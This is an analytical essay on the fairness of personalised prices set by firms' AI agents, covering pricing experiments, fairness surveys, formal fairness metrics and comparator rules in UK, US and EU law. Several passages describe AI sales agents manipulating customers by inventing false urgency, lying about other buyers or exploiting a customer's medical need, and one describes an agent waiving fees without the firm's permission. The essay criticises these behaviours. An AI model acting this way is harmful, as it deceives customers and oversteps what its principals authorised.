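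Personal prices raised ZipRecruiter's revenue by 19% over the best single price, $327, and cut total consumer surplus by 25%. Revenue was close to profit because an extra customer cost the company almost nothing. Even with the fall in surplus, 63% of customers would have paid less than $327, while a minority would have lost a lot. The customers who gained tended to be smaller firms with part-time staff, and those who paid more tended to be larger firms that offered more benefits. Personal prices are better overall, despite the fall in total consumer surplus, if one gives enough extra weight to the customers who get the least out of the service. With the cap, which ZipRecruiter's managers wanted, total consumer surplus fell by only 2%.

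That 63% is less impressive than it sounds, because the "winners" paid less than a price that ZipRecruiter had never charged. The firm had been charging $99, and every personal price in the calculation was higher than that. Dubé and Misra argue that the comparison is fair because ZipRecruiter was already rethinking its prices and would eventually have found that it could charge more. The firm soon raised its price to $249. Compared with that price, capped personal prices reduced consumer surplus by 11%.

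A second experiment that autumn tested the predictions on more than 5,000 new customers. Average revenue was $22.57 at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with capped personal prices. The gain from $249 to personal prices was fairly uncertain, with an 87% probability that personal prices were more profitable. Both experiments involved businesses that could only accept or reject a quote, so they didn't measure how much an agent could gain by haggling with households.

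### Low income

Coker and Izaret, of Boston Consulting Group, think that firms should charge people a share of their willingness to pay, perhaps half. They compare Alice, a businesswoman who earns $25,000 a month, with Bob, a student who lives on $2,500. A journal could earn $40 by charging them $20 each or by charging Alice $35 and Bob $5. But $15 matters much more to Bob than to Alice, and by Coker and Izaret's calculation the unequal prices raise their combined benefit from the subscriptions by about 4%. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, likewise argues that personal discounts go to price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes.

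Willingness to pay is a poor guide to income. Coker and Izaret acknowledge that people may be willing to pay more because they are rich or because they need the product more. Shiller gives the example of a poor single mother with two jobs. An algorithm might charge her more after detecting that she doesn't have time to compare prices. A firm that wants to maximise profit will follow willingness to pay even when it doesn't match income, so the case for helping poorer customers supports using income directly.

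An announced discount does that better than a secret one. Steinberg points out that with cheaper bus fares for pensioners, everyone can see who benefits and why, and anyone who qualifies can claim the fare. But people may have to prove that they are poor, which can be humiliating. The surveys by Kahneman and colleagues don't suggest that the public expects firms to offer poorer people better terms. Most respondents found it acceptable for the landlord to raise the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, and the researchers conclude that people's rules of fairness in markets don't require charity. A low income seems a good reason for a firm to offer better terms, but it would be hard to show that every firm must.

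### Loyalty

Firms often give regular customers better terms, partly to thank them and partly because keeping a customer is cheaper than finding a new one. Most loyalty schemes are open to anyone. But a firm that can identify its loyal customers also knows they are unlikely to leave. Retailers offer discounts to customers who haven't bought anything for a while (Spivack 2026, *The Price is Right*), which leaves the people who kept buying paying more.

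In a similar case from the Canadian surveys, a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and so probably won't move, and raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Of the 157 people asked, 91% called this unfair, the largest majority among the cases quoted here.

Many people also dislike such deals when they benefit from them. In a survey that Coker and Izaret cite, 72% disagreed that it was OK for a shop to charge them less than other customers because it was more eager to keep their business.

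An existing relationship seems to matter more when a firm wants to make someone's terms worse. In another of the Canadian questions, a photocopying shop paid its one employee $9 an hour, and other shops had started hiring at $7. Most respondents (83%) thought it unfair to cut the employee's pay to $7, but only 27% thought it unfair to pay a replacement $7 if the employee left. On this view, a loyal customer has a stronger claim to keep their old terms than to get better terms than a newcomer.

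### Urgency and ignorance

Urgency is the weakest of these reasons. In a survey, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm. A serious argument for such increases is that high prices in a shortage discourage hoarding and attract new supplies. But that argument supports raising the price for everyone in town, not just for the one customer who can't get out of the driveway.

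The English philosopher John Locke considered a ship that had lost all its anchors and met another ship with one to spare. In the passage that Coker and Izaret quote, he says the seller should ask the same price it would ask of a ship that wasn't in distress. Elegido observes that if sellers should charge people what they are willing to pay, then a seller who charged a desperate buyer less would be acting unfairly, which is perverse. Coker and Izaret accept the point and exclude exploitation and price gouging from their proposal.

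Customers will often tell an agent things that reveal both how much they may cost the firm and how urgently they need its service. Suppose Ben wants a repair contract for his fridge, and says that it is making a strange noise and that he keeps his insulin in it. The noise may mean that the contract will cost more to honour, and the firm could reasonably charge for that. The agent learns from the insulin only that Ben badly needs the contract.

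The same distinction applies to pay. In one survey question, an employer in a town with high unemployment asks four equally qualified candidates for the lowest salary they would take and hires the one who names the lowest figure. Of the respondents, 64% thought this unfair. Some nurses report reverse auctions for shifts that work in much the same way, and the nurse who most needs the shift is the least able to hold out for higher pay.

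Letting people profit from what they know is easier to justify, because finding a good deal takes effort. The hotel guest who paid $80 had gone online and booked ahead, and the guest who paid $300 could have done the same. But if the firm's agent makes up a new price for each customer, Ben can't find out what Ana paid, however hard he tries.

Grochowski (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Price Fairness* that fairness doesn't require identical prices, and that the central problem is a new imbalance of information, in which firms using algorithmic pricing learn a great deal about customers who can see almost nothing in return. The article proposes three safeguards. Firms would have to explain the main factors and data behind a personal price. Customers would get a usable reference price, such as the price without personalisation or a typical price for a group. Customers could also stop pricing systems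 from using sensitive kinds of data about them.

The reference price looks like the most valuable of the three. Elegido's test for a just price depends on a substantial portion of buyers paying it, and Coker and Izaret point out that if all prices were personal, no two people might pay the same. They see this as a reason to drop the test, but it could equally be a reason to require firms to keep a price that anyone can get. Dual entitlement also needs a reference point, and firms can manipulate that point. When a car dealer added $200 to the list price during a shortage, 71% of respondents called it unfair, but when a dealer withdrew a $200 discount, only 42% did. A firm could therefore inflate its list price and call every personal price a discount. Spivack recommends that personal discounts start from a real baseline price, which would prevent this.

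The right to exclude data is less reliable, because a haggling agent can still infer it from the conversation. Excluding data can also leave customers worse off. In Dubé and Misra's calculations, customers lost almost $1 more in surplus on average when ZipRecruiter could use only the benefits they offered staff than when it could also use company type and number of vacancies.

Explanations would reveal bad reasons but can't make them good. For example, "We estimated that you would pay $110" honestly explains a price without justifying it. Steinberg imagined the shop sending Bill essentially this letter.

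### Chance

In ZipRecruiter's first experiment, two identical businesses could have received quotes of $19 and $399. The difference can still be called fair because the firm set prices at random, without judging any customer. Every customer had the same chance of the low price, and the firm couldn't use the draw to single out women or poor neighbourhoods. Random prices are also the cleanest way for a firm to learn how customers respond.

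One objection to random pricing is that lotteries make most sense when there isn't enough for everyone. A hospital with one spare kidney can't divide it between two patients, but a firm that can sell to Ana for $85 can usually sell to Ben for $85 too. Customers also can't tell a random price from a targeted one. In 2000, shoppers found that Amazon was giving different people discounts of 30%, 35% or 40% on the same DVDs. As Marcoux recounts, Amazon called it a random price test, critics suspected profiling, and after weeks of bad press the company offered to refund the difference. Random pricing is easier to defend in a short experiment with proper records than as a permanent feature of an agent such as FishBargain, which draws its counter-offers at random in every negotiation.

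### Can both sides play?

Ana might have paid less because she haggled better. Someone who haggles over $13 probably cares about it more than someone who doesn't, so the discount may reach the people who value it most without anyone having to ask about their income. People can also learn to haggle, whereas they can't change their age. The case against the discount is that haggling takes confidence, fluency and spare time, which have nothing to do with the cost of repairing a fridge.

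Haggling is also much older than the fixed price, which Spivack says American Quakers reportedly pioneered in the nineteenth century. It would be strange to condemn the way people have traded for most of history. But haggling gives up some of the protection of fixed prices. *A Brief Note on Price Discrimination* (2009) describes the impersonality of fixed prices as a promise not to act on personal values such as racism.

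The defense that both sides can haggle was reasonable for a market stall, but it is weaker for a firm's agent. The merchant knew more about rugs but could lose an afternoon to one stubborn customer, and the customer could exploit that. A firm's agent loses almost nothing if Ben argues for three hours. He may buy one repair contract a year, while the firm can use records of thousands of negotiations to learn which replies make people give in. He also doesn't know the lowest price the agent may accept.

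Steinberg's standard for fair competition over prices includes buyers having a say in their own price. By that standard, a bot that haggles is better than a system that sets a price without consulting the buyer. But if the agent has already estimated that Ben will pay at most $110, haggling may not give him much say.

He could send a buyer's agent, which wouldn't tire either, but it might reveal what he would pay, as in Alavi and Nozari's experiment. Customers with better software would also get better terms, and the firm's agent would still have the advantage over anyone who came without one.

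Scale also matters. If a merchant disliked a customer, the customer could walk to the next stall. If an agent tends to offer worse terms to people who write in a certain way, it will do so to all of them, and a rival firm may be using the same model. But a firm's computers can also record every discount, which is more than a shop assistant can remember. This makes inconsistency harder to excuse, because the firm could have looked up what it gave the last customer.

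The argument that both sides can bargain is a decent defence of an £8 price difference on a mattress that has a posted price and plenty of competitors, but a poor defence of differences in debt settlements, or of differences between people who knew they could haggle and people who didn't.

### How far an agent's loyalty goes

A salesperson has a duty to seek good terms for the employer, and a firm will want the same from its AI agent. An agent that told every customer the lowest price the firm could accept would be no use to the firm. But acting for someone else doesn't make a wrong act permissible. If it would be wrong for the shop's owner to charge Ben more because of his insulin, it would also be wrong for the owner to have an AI agent do it.

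Loyalty to the firm can justify keeping quiet about its minimum price, but it is much harder to see how it could justify lying about another buyer or inventing a deadline. FishBargain's speaking styles include creating a sense of urgency. If the urgency is false, the agent is exploiting a weakness that it created.

Human salespeople don't always push as hard as they could. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people who make decisions for firms may simply prefer to act fairly. They asked respondents how many of ten mechanics would do a cheap repair when they could get away with replacing an expensive part. The average answer was 3.6 for a regular customer and 3.7 for a tourist who would never come back, so respondents evidently expected a minority of mechanics to be honest even without a reward. A firm that replaces its sales staff with an agent trained only to get the highest price loses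 that restraint unless it builds some into the agent.

An agent that decides case by case when to be lenient is spending the firm's money without permission, and it will treat comparable customers unevenly. If it waives a late fee for a customer who mentions a death in the family, another bereaved customer who says nothing will still pay. The firm would do better to make bereavement a reason to waive the fee, tell its customers so, and have the agent ask customers whether it applies.

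## Formal rules for treating similar people similarly

After a firm decides which facts may affect a customer's terms, it must also decide how much each fact may change them. A customer who costs $4 more to serve can't easily object to paying $4 more, but might well object to paying $40 more.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote the best-known rule of this kind. It covers any system that sorts people, and one of their examples is a credit card company deciding which card, with which terms, to show each visitor to a website. They assume that someone, perhaps a regulator, has supplied a number d(x, y) for how different two people x and y are for the decision in question. It is 0 if they are alike in every way that matters. The system may use chance, so it gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, M(x) for one and M(y) for the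 other. The rule is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it must not exceed the distance between the two people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

One choice for D is total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability across all outcomes and halves the total. Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of an $85 quote and a 30% chance of a $98 quote, while Ben's chances are 40% and 60%. Each probability differs by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3, and the firm complies only if d(Ana, Ben) is at least that large. If Ana and Ben are fully comparable, their probabilities must match.

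The firm can do as it likes within the rule. Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find the probabilities that serve the firm best without breaking the rule.

### A version for prices

Total variation works badly for prices because it ignores their size. If Ana always paid $90 and Ben always paid $90.01, the distance would be 1, the same as if he always paid $900. When each person gets one definite price, it makes more sense to compare the prices in dollars:

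|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here p(x) is the price for x, and L is the price difference allowed for each unit of difference between the people. Suppose d is the difference in expected service cost and L is 1, so the firm may pass on extra costs but no more. One customer costs $60 to serve and pays $90, and another costs $64 and pays $104. The prices differ by $14, which is $10 more than the rule allows. The firm could comply by lowering the second price to $94, but it could also comply by raising the first to $100, which would benefit only the firm.

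The choice of L matters as much as the choice of d. With L at 3.5 the original prices would pass, and with L at 0 everyone would have to pay the same.

The rule never requires prices to differ. The firm could charge $90 both to a customer who costs $60 and to one who costs $85. It could even charge more to a customer who costs less. For example, it could charge $94 to a customer who costs $60 and $90 to one who costs $64, because the prices and the costs both differ by $4.

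On the other hand, the rule is strict about cut-offs. Suppose the firm adds $20 for anyone who lives more than two hours from a technician. Two customers who live just on either side of that line cost almost the same to serve, so under the rule the firm can't charge one $20 more than the other. A pensioner discount fails in the same way if d measures age, because a customer pays more the day before the qualifying birthday than the day after. People accept cut-offs like these because they are public and easy to apply, but the formula doesn't account for that.

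The choice of what d measures can determine whether a price gap is allowed. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (2023) proposes a Lipschitz rule in which customers count as similar if their utility from the product is similar, even if they have little else in common. Suppose Ana and Ben cost the same to serve, but Ana would pay up to $88 and Ben up to $110. With L at 1, a rule based on cost allows no gap between their prices. A rule based on utility, if we take that to mean willingness to pay, allows a gap of up to $22, so it permits the $13 difference between their quotes. Someone who thinks Ben's willingness to pay is a bad reason to charge him more will reject the utility rule, however precisely it is written.

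A cruder rule drops d and caps the gap between any two customers' prices. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a $2 cap on the difference, which allows prices of $1 and $3 but not $1 and $4. A cap of 2 on the ratio allows $2 and $4 but not $2 and $5. Caps are easy to check because nobody has to decide who is comparable. But they let the firm charge identical customers different prices if the gap is within the cap, and they forbid a larger gap even when it reflects a large difference in cost.

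### Coin-flip prices

Now suppose an agent flips a coin for each customer and quotes either $90 or $110. Everyone has the same probabilities, so D is 0 for every pair of customers and the agent satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, whatever d is. Yet two identical customers have a 50% chance of getting quotes $20 apart. Under the price version, the agent passes if p(x) is the average price, which is $100 for everyone, but fails if p(x) is the price the customer sees.

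Economic Forces' *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* (2025) defends the grocery service's price tests, partly because random prices don't single anyone out. It also argues that consumers do better with random prices than with a steady price equal to their average, because they buy more when the price is low and less when it is high.

That is true, but the gain can be small. Suppose customers want one unit each, and the most they would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $200. At a steady $100, the average consumer surplus is $25, counting people who don't buy as zero. With the coin flip it is $25.25. The whole increase goes to people who would pay between $90 and $110. Someone who would pay $95 never buys at $100 but now has an even chance of buying at $90. Someone who would pay $150 gains either $40 or $60 instead of a certain $50, so the coin flip adds risk without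 raising their average gain. Economic Forces acknowledges that the argument leaves out risk aversion. The average price may also change, since a firm may raise its price after a test, as ZipRecruiter did.

The argument against random prices is that a firm can treat its customers equally without a lottery. *The Equality of Lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries for school places, but only as a second best when people with equal claims can't share something equally. A firm that gives a random half of its customers $20 off could instead give all of them $10 off.

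Equal treatment can be taken too far. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, however little. On that view, charging everyone $110 would be fairer than flipping a coin to give half the customers a lower price, even though half would pay more and none would pay less. Saunders thinks that withholding a good from everyone for the sake of equality is usually a needless waste.

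Much depends on whether customers have any claim to the low price. On Elegido's view of fair prices, the coin flip doesn't deprive Ben of anything he was owed. But a firm that promises to treat comparable customers alike has more or less granted them equal claims, so Saunders's argument counts against the firm. I think such a firm treats people alike before the coin lands but differently afterwards, and its promise probably covers both stages.

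The lottery also has to be actually random. Saunders prefers an artificial lottery to a "natural" one where people suspect that the natural one is biased. A language model that varies its offers for no obvious reason is closer to a natural lottery, because the variation could look random while favouring people who write in a certain way. Even FishBargain's random counter-offers depend partly on the buyer's last offer, so buyers who open with different offers don't have the same chance of getting a given counter-offer.

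Random prices also reward people who ask again. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that a randomised system may treat even the same person differently from one try to the next. A buyer's agent that asked for eleven fresh quotes would have a better than 99.9% chance of seeing $90 at least once, while someone who asked once would have a 50% chance. The firm could prevent this by calculating each customer's price from a scrambled account number. But then an unlucky customer would pay the higher price on every purchase, and a nearly identical customer could still pay $20 less. According to the same paper, an earlier method for removing randomness also typically gave similar people very different results.

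Amazon randomises across products and days instead. Amazon Science's *The science of price experiments in the Amazon Store* explains that all visitors see the same price for a product at any given moment. In one design, each product is randomly assigned either the old pricing policy or the new one each day. Because the effects of one day's price can carry over to the next, another design switches less often and discards the first week of data after each switch. Identical customers may still pay different prices on different days, as happens in any shop that changes its prices. A firm could test its agent's discount limits the same way.

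### Equal averages across groups

Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, define four kinds of group fairness for a seller who sets one price for each of two groups. The groups could face the same price, be equally likely to buy (equal demand), or get the same average consumer surplus. Under the fourth definition, the people who don't buy must value the product equally, on average, in both groups.

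A seller offers a product that costs nothing to supply to two groups of equal size. Willingness to pay is spread evenly from $0 to $100 in the first group and from $0 to $200 in the second. We call the first group poorer, though people can value a product less for other reasons. At a price of p, the share who buy is 1 − p/100 in the poorer group and 1 − p/200 in the richer one. Multiplying each share by p gives the profit per person, which is highest at $50 in the poorer group and $100 in the richer one. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns p(2 − 3p/200) from each pair of customers, one per group, and earns the most at $66.67. Requiring equal surplus produces a third pair of prices.

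| Pricing | Price (poorer, richer) | Share who buy | Consumer surplus per person | Profit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $50, $100 | 50%, 50% | $12.50, $25.00 | $75.00 |
| Equal prices | $66.67, $66.67 | 33%, 67% | $5.56, $44.44 | $66.67 |
| Equal surplus | $39.64, $114.64 | 60%, 43% | $18.21, $18.21 | $72.86 |

Moving from separate prices to a single price raises total consumer surplus from $37.50 to $50 per pair. The richer group's surplus rises by more than this $12.50 increase, while the poorer group's surplus falls by more than half and a third of its buyers stop buying.

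The rules conflict because groups that value a product differently respond differently to the same price. Cohen and colleagues prove that no prices can satisfy all four rules if average willingness to pay differs between the groups. When willingness to pay is spread evenly from zero, as in this example, the only two rules that can hold together are equal prices and the rule about non-buyers. Separate prices gave equal demand here only because the product cost nothing to produce. If each copy cost $20 to produce, the most profitable prices would be $60 and $110, and 40% of the first group and 45% of the second would buy.

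A single price can also help no one. Suppose willingness to pay in the richer group runs up to $400. With separate prices, the seller charges the poorer group $50 and the richer group $200. If it must charge everyone the same price, $200 is the most profitable. The richer group pays the same as before, nobody in the poorer group buys, and profit falls from $125 to $100 per pair. Cohen and colleagues show that sellers are more likely to price a group out when the other group is much larger or values the product much more.

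A looser rule would avoid that here. If the seller only had to halve the $150 gap, it would charge $65 and $140. Total consumer surplus would rise from $62.50 to about $90.60 per pair, but the poorer group's surplus would still fall from $12.50 to about $6.10. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that a little price equality raises total welfare (profit plus consumer surplus), while too much can reduce it. In the same model, requiring equal demand or equal surplus always reduces total welfare if the groups weren't already equal in that respect.

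Total welfare doesn't show how that welfare is divided. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) considers rules that require parity between groups and "Rawlsian" rules, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. Of the three options in the table, the single price leaves the poorer group with the least surplus.

The right rule may depend on the product. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) suggests charging different groups the same average price for consumer goods. For insurance and lending, where customers differ in risk, it suggests charging the same price to people from different groups who match on the other facts used to set the price.

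Charging the same price to customers with the same appliance can conflict with charging men and women the same average price. Suppose an agent selling repair contracts charges $100 to cover an older appliance and $80 to cover a newer one, and that 70% of women but only 30% of men own older ones. Men and women with the same appliance pay the same, but women pay $94 on average and men pay $86. To equalise those averages while still charging $20 more for older appliances, the agent would have to know each customer's sex and charge women $8 less than men for the same appliance.

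Random prices can satisfy two group fairness rules at once and still earn more than a single price for everyone. Xu, Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Doubly Fair Dynamic Pricing*, require both the average price offered and the average price paid to be equal across groups. In their example, group 1 makes up 30% of customers and group 2 makes up 70%. Half of each group would pay $1. At 62.5 cents, 60% of group 1 would buy, and at 70 cents, 80% of group 2 would. The best single price for everyone is $1, which earns 50 cents per customer.

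Instead, the seller offers group 1 a price of 62.5 cents with probability 20/29 and $1 otherwise. It offers group 2 a price of 70 cents with probability 25/29 and $1 otherwise. In both groups, the average offer is now about 74 cents and the average price paid is about 73 cents. Revenue rises to 51 cents per customer.

But nobody in group 2 can get the 62.5-cent price, and members of group 1 are more than twice as likely to face the full dollar. The total variation distance between the two groups' price probabilities is 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap that large would violate Dwork and colleagues' condition for two people who differed only in their group.

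Comparing only the prices people paid would miss unequal quotes that people turned down. Suppose an agent quoted $80 to every man and to half of the women, and $300 to the other women, who all declined. The average price paid would be $80 for both sexes.

### Counterfactuals and envy

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. Under the definition in the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a system is fair to Ben if his protected characteristic has no causal influence on what he gets. Ignoring the characteristic isn't enough, because proxies for it remain.

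The simplest test is to change one fact about a person and run the system again. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and Khern-am-nuai did this with the profiles of online freelancers in *When AI Sets Wages*. GPT-4o recommended an average of $71.12 an hour for freelancers in the United States, and $32.81 when the researchers changed only the location to the Philippines. Swapping a male first name for a female one made no significant difference.

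Such a test can miss indirect effects. If a woman had been born a man, she might have had a different career, and so a different profile. A full counterfactual comparison needs a causal model of those differences, and someone has to decide which of them should be allowed to affect her pay.

Envy-freeness requires that nobody would prefer someone else's deal to their own. If everyone buys the same thing, this means equal prices, since Ben, who is charged $98, would rather pay Ana's $85. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) uses a milder, related measure that compares each customer's price with the average price their contacts paid. If Ben's friends paid $85, $90 and $95, he paid $8 more than their average. The weakness is that this gap would be zero if his friends had all paid $98 too, even if the rest of the city paid $85.

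### When the outcome is a whole bargain

Envy-freeness is more useful when deals differ in several ways. Suppose Ana pays $85 for a repair contract without cancellation rights, and Ben pays $98 for one with free cancellation. The right to cancel is worth $2 to Ana and $15 to Ben, and costs the firm $5 on average. Neither envies the other, because if they swapped deals, Ben would save $13 but lose a right worth $15 to him, and Ana would pay $13 more for a right worth $2 to her.

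A price rule needs a single number for each deal, so the firm has to convert the other terms into money, and the comparison depends on how it does this. If it subtracts what the cancellation right costs to provide, Ben pays a net price of $93 and is $8 worse off than Ana, but if it subtracts what the right is worth to each customer, he pays a net $83 and is $2 better off. The firm could avoid this conversion by applying a separate rule to each term, but then Ana couldn't accept fewer rights in return for a lower price unless the rules made an exception for choices open to both customers.

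Dwork and colleagues' condition can cover whole bargains, since an outcome can be any combination of terms. They show that the condition still holds if another system processes the outcome without using information about the person again. But a haggling agent uses that information each time it replies, so small differences can build up over several turns. Suppose two comparable customers type exactly the same words, and on each of six turns the agent's probabilities for them differ by at most 0.05. By the end, the probabilities for the whole conversation could differ by about 0.26.

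An agent that knew only what its customers typed would treat identical conversations identically, but customers rarely type the same words, and the agent could still charge a curt customer more than a friendly one. So d has to compare conversations as well as people. If quoting a rival's price counts as a relevant difference and a friendly tone doesn't, two customers who differ only in tone are at distance 0, and the agent must give them the same chance of every possible deal, including no deal.

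## How the comparison class is chosen

Someone has to decide that a rival's quote is a relevant difference between two customers and that a friendly tone isn't. The principle of equal treatment isn't enough to settle this. The American law professor Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that "treat likes alike" has no content until outside values determine which people are alike. He thought that once we have those values, the principle is superfluous. If a firm has decided to price a repair contract at the expected cost of repairs plus 10%, it can work out Ben's price without looking at Ana's. Westen concluded that we should give up the language of equality because it causes confusion.

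The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second half goes too far. Often no outside standard determines the right price. A repair contract may be fair at either $85 or $98, and Ben then has a complaint about being charged $98 only because Ana was charged $85. The firm also owes him a reason for the difference, which it wouldn't owe him if he simply found $98 expensive.

Deciding who is comparable therefore requires outside values. William Cohen's *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* describes the same difficulty in American constitutional law, where a judge cannot determine from the idea of equality alone whether two people are "similarly situated". In practice, legislators, courts, regulators, firms and customers have all decided who counts as comparable, and their answers differ a good deal.

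### What the law compares

Under section 23 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, there must be "no material difference between the circumstances" of the two cases compared in a discrimination claim. The test is deliberately open, so tribunals mostly decide which differences are material, but Parliament decided some itself. In a case about sexual orientation, for instance, it is not a material difference that one person is married and the other is in a civil partnership.

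theHRDIRECTOR's *Different comparators needed for related allegations of direct race discrimination* explains that one claimant may need several comparators. If an agent charged Ben more and later refused to waive his late fee, he should compare his price with what other buyers paid, and the refusal with how the agent treated other late payers.

A hypothetical comparator needs a careful description, because the claim that "someone else would have got a better deal" means little until one says what that person has in common with the claimant. Thompsons' *Hypothetical comparator* describes a case in which a tribunal thought that a school would more readily have believed a heterosexual teacher who gave the same explanation as the claimant. The school appealed on the ground that the tribunal hadn't identified a comparator in materially similar circumstances. The appeal tribunal criticised the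 first tribunal for assuming, without explanation, that a reference to grooming in a report had influenced the disciplinary panel.

The choice of comparator can decide a case. Lord Justice Bean (2017), in *Williams v Swansea University Pension & Assurance Scheme*, considered a man whose disability led him first to work part-time and then to retire at 38. His pension was far better than a non-disabled colleague could have got at that age. But part of it depended on his final, part-time salary, so it was worse than the pension of a colleague whom a sudden stroke had forced to retire from full-time work.

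The claim relied on a section of the Act that forbids treating a disabled person "unfavourably" because of something arising from the disability. In the Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Carnwath (2018) took the meaning of "unfavourably" to be the central issue. The section doesn't say "less favourably", which would require a comparison with somebody else. The court saw nothing unfavourable in a pension that Williams could get only because he was disabled, so it ruled against him. Some protections for customers can also work without a comparator. For example, a ban on false deadlines protects Ben regardless of what the agent told Ana.

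Employers can also win by showing that the groups are not comparable, before they have to justify treating them differently. Employment Cases Update's *Smith v Department for Business & Skills* describes a severance scheme that capped payments at six months' pay for staff aged 60 or over. Younger staff could get up to 21 months' pay but would have to accept a reduced pension if they drew it early. A preliminary hearing considered only whether the two groups were in materially different circumstances, not whether the scheme was justified.

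American courts ask whether an employee and a comparator were "similarly situated". In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), a federal appeals court settled on "similarly situated in all material respects", after some of its earlier decisions had required "nearly identical" comparators. Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her police department required in training. Years later, the department gave two white male officers 90 days to get fit enough to pass a physical test. The court held that they weren't valid comparators, partly because of the gap in time and because different policies applied. These differences were real, but an employer who looks for differences afterwards will nearly always find some.

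The Robinson-Patman Act, a US law of 1936, restricts charging different buyers different prices for commodities "of like grade and quality" where this may harm competition, so a comparison under the Act starts with the goods and then turns to the customers. In 1966, the US Supreme Court held that evaporated milk sold under the Borden brand was of like grade and quality to the same milk sold under shops' own labels, although shoppers would pay more for the brand. A seller can defend a price gap by showing that it makes only "due allowance" for differences in the cost of making, selling or delivering the goods. The Act wouldn't help Ben, since a repair contract is a service and he isn't competing with Ana, but any firm's agent will face the problem that the cost defence addresses, which is that some customers cost more to serve than others.

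Few sellers know what each customer costs to serve, so they average over groups. In *United States v. Borden* (1962), two Chicago dairies had given two grocery chains better prices than independent shops, and defended this with the average cost of serving each group. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that a seller may use averages only if the members of a group have enough "selfsameness" for the average to be a reasonable guide to any one of them. The dairies had put large and small independents together without showing that all of them used the services that made independents expensive to serve. If a firm's agent charges Ben extra because people in his postcode cost more, it is fair to ask how similar those people are.

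In American insurance, state laws commonly forbid rates that are "unfairly discriminatory". Under a widely used model law, rates meet that description when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". The comparison class therefore depends almost entirely on expected cost. A young driver and an old one aren't comparable if their expected claims differ, and charging them the same price may itself be unfair.

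European law shows that a legislature can bar sellers from basing prices on a trait even when it accurately predicts cost. A 2004 directive told insurers to stop using sex to set premiums but let member states make exceptions where good statistics showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exception. The Council of the European Union replied that men and women might not be in comparable situations, since their risks could differ. In 2011, the European Court of Justice struck the exception down with effect from December 2012. The court reasoned that the directive rested on the premise that men and women were comparable for insurance, and that an exception with no end date contradicted that premise. Because the legislature had already put both sexes in the same class, the court didn't have to find that they had the same number of crashes.

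### The same customer, imagined as new

British insurers used to offer new customers low prices and then raise them a little at each renewal, a practice called price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, has banned this for home and motor insurance since January 2022. Under its *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, the renewal price can't be higher than the "equivalent new business price", which is what the firm would charge the same customer if they were new.

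Suppose Ben bought car insurance five years ago through a price comparison website. When the insurer prepares his renewal notice, it has to work out what it would charge a new customer with his car, address and driving record who came through that website. If that price is £480 and new customers also get a £40 shopping voucher, it can charge him at most £440. It can't base his price on the £520 it charges people who buy by phone. If a tracking device in his car has shown that he brakes hard, the insurer must take that into account, even though it wouldn't have such data about an actual new customer.

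Much of the rule is there to stop insurers from getting around it. If an insurer no longer sells Ben's policy to new customers, it must find a closely matching product and adjust the price only for real differences in cover or cost. Discounts, cashback and a free month all count towards the new customer's price. Toys don't count, and neither does a chance to win back the premium, so an insurer could offer that chance only to new customers. But the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices*, a set of answers to firms' questions, warns that a "prize draw" in which every new customer wins a discount may break the rules.

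The imagined customer shares Ben's age, car and address, and differs only in how long he has been a customer. Nobody has to find a second person like Ben, and the insurer can't object, as it could with Ana, that the two differ in some other way.

But the rule compares Ben's price only with what he would pay as a new customer. The insurer still chooses its customer groups, and the FCA gives the example of one group that pays the expected cost of claims plus 20% and another that pays 25% on top. If Ana is in the first group and Ben is in the second, he pays more than she does for the same risk. He would have paid more as a new customer too, so the rule allows the gap.

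The grouping can also bring back a loyalty gap, with renewing customers paying more on average than new ones. Suppose claims cost £400 per customer, so that the groups pay £480 and £500, and 50 people from each group join. They pay £490 on average. After a year, 20 of the first group and 40 of the second renew at unchanged prices, so renewing customers pay £493.33 on average. The FCA accepts this gap. It expects people who care less about price to stay longer, and its rule only forbids margins that grow with tenure within a group.

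### What the insurance rule achieved

In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined about a tenth of the policies of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was in effect evaluating its own remedies.

| Average price | 2019 to 2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
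| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the extra amount existing customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Most of the change came from higher prices for new customers. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £20.76 more than existing ones, and the gap grew to £109.19. Chan and colleagues count this as a success too. Existing motor customers have fewer or cheaper accidents on average, so they should have been paying much less all along. Insurers were overcharging them for their risk even though the two groups paid nearly equal prices.

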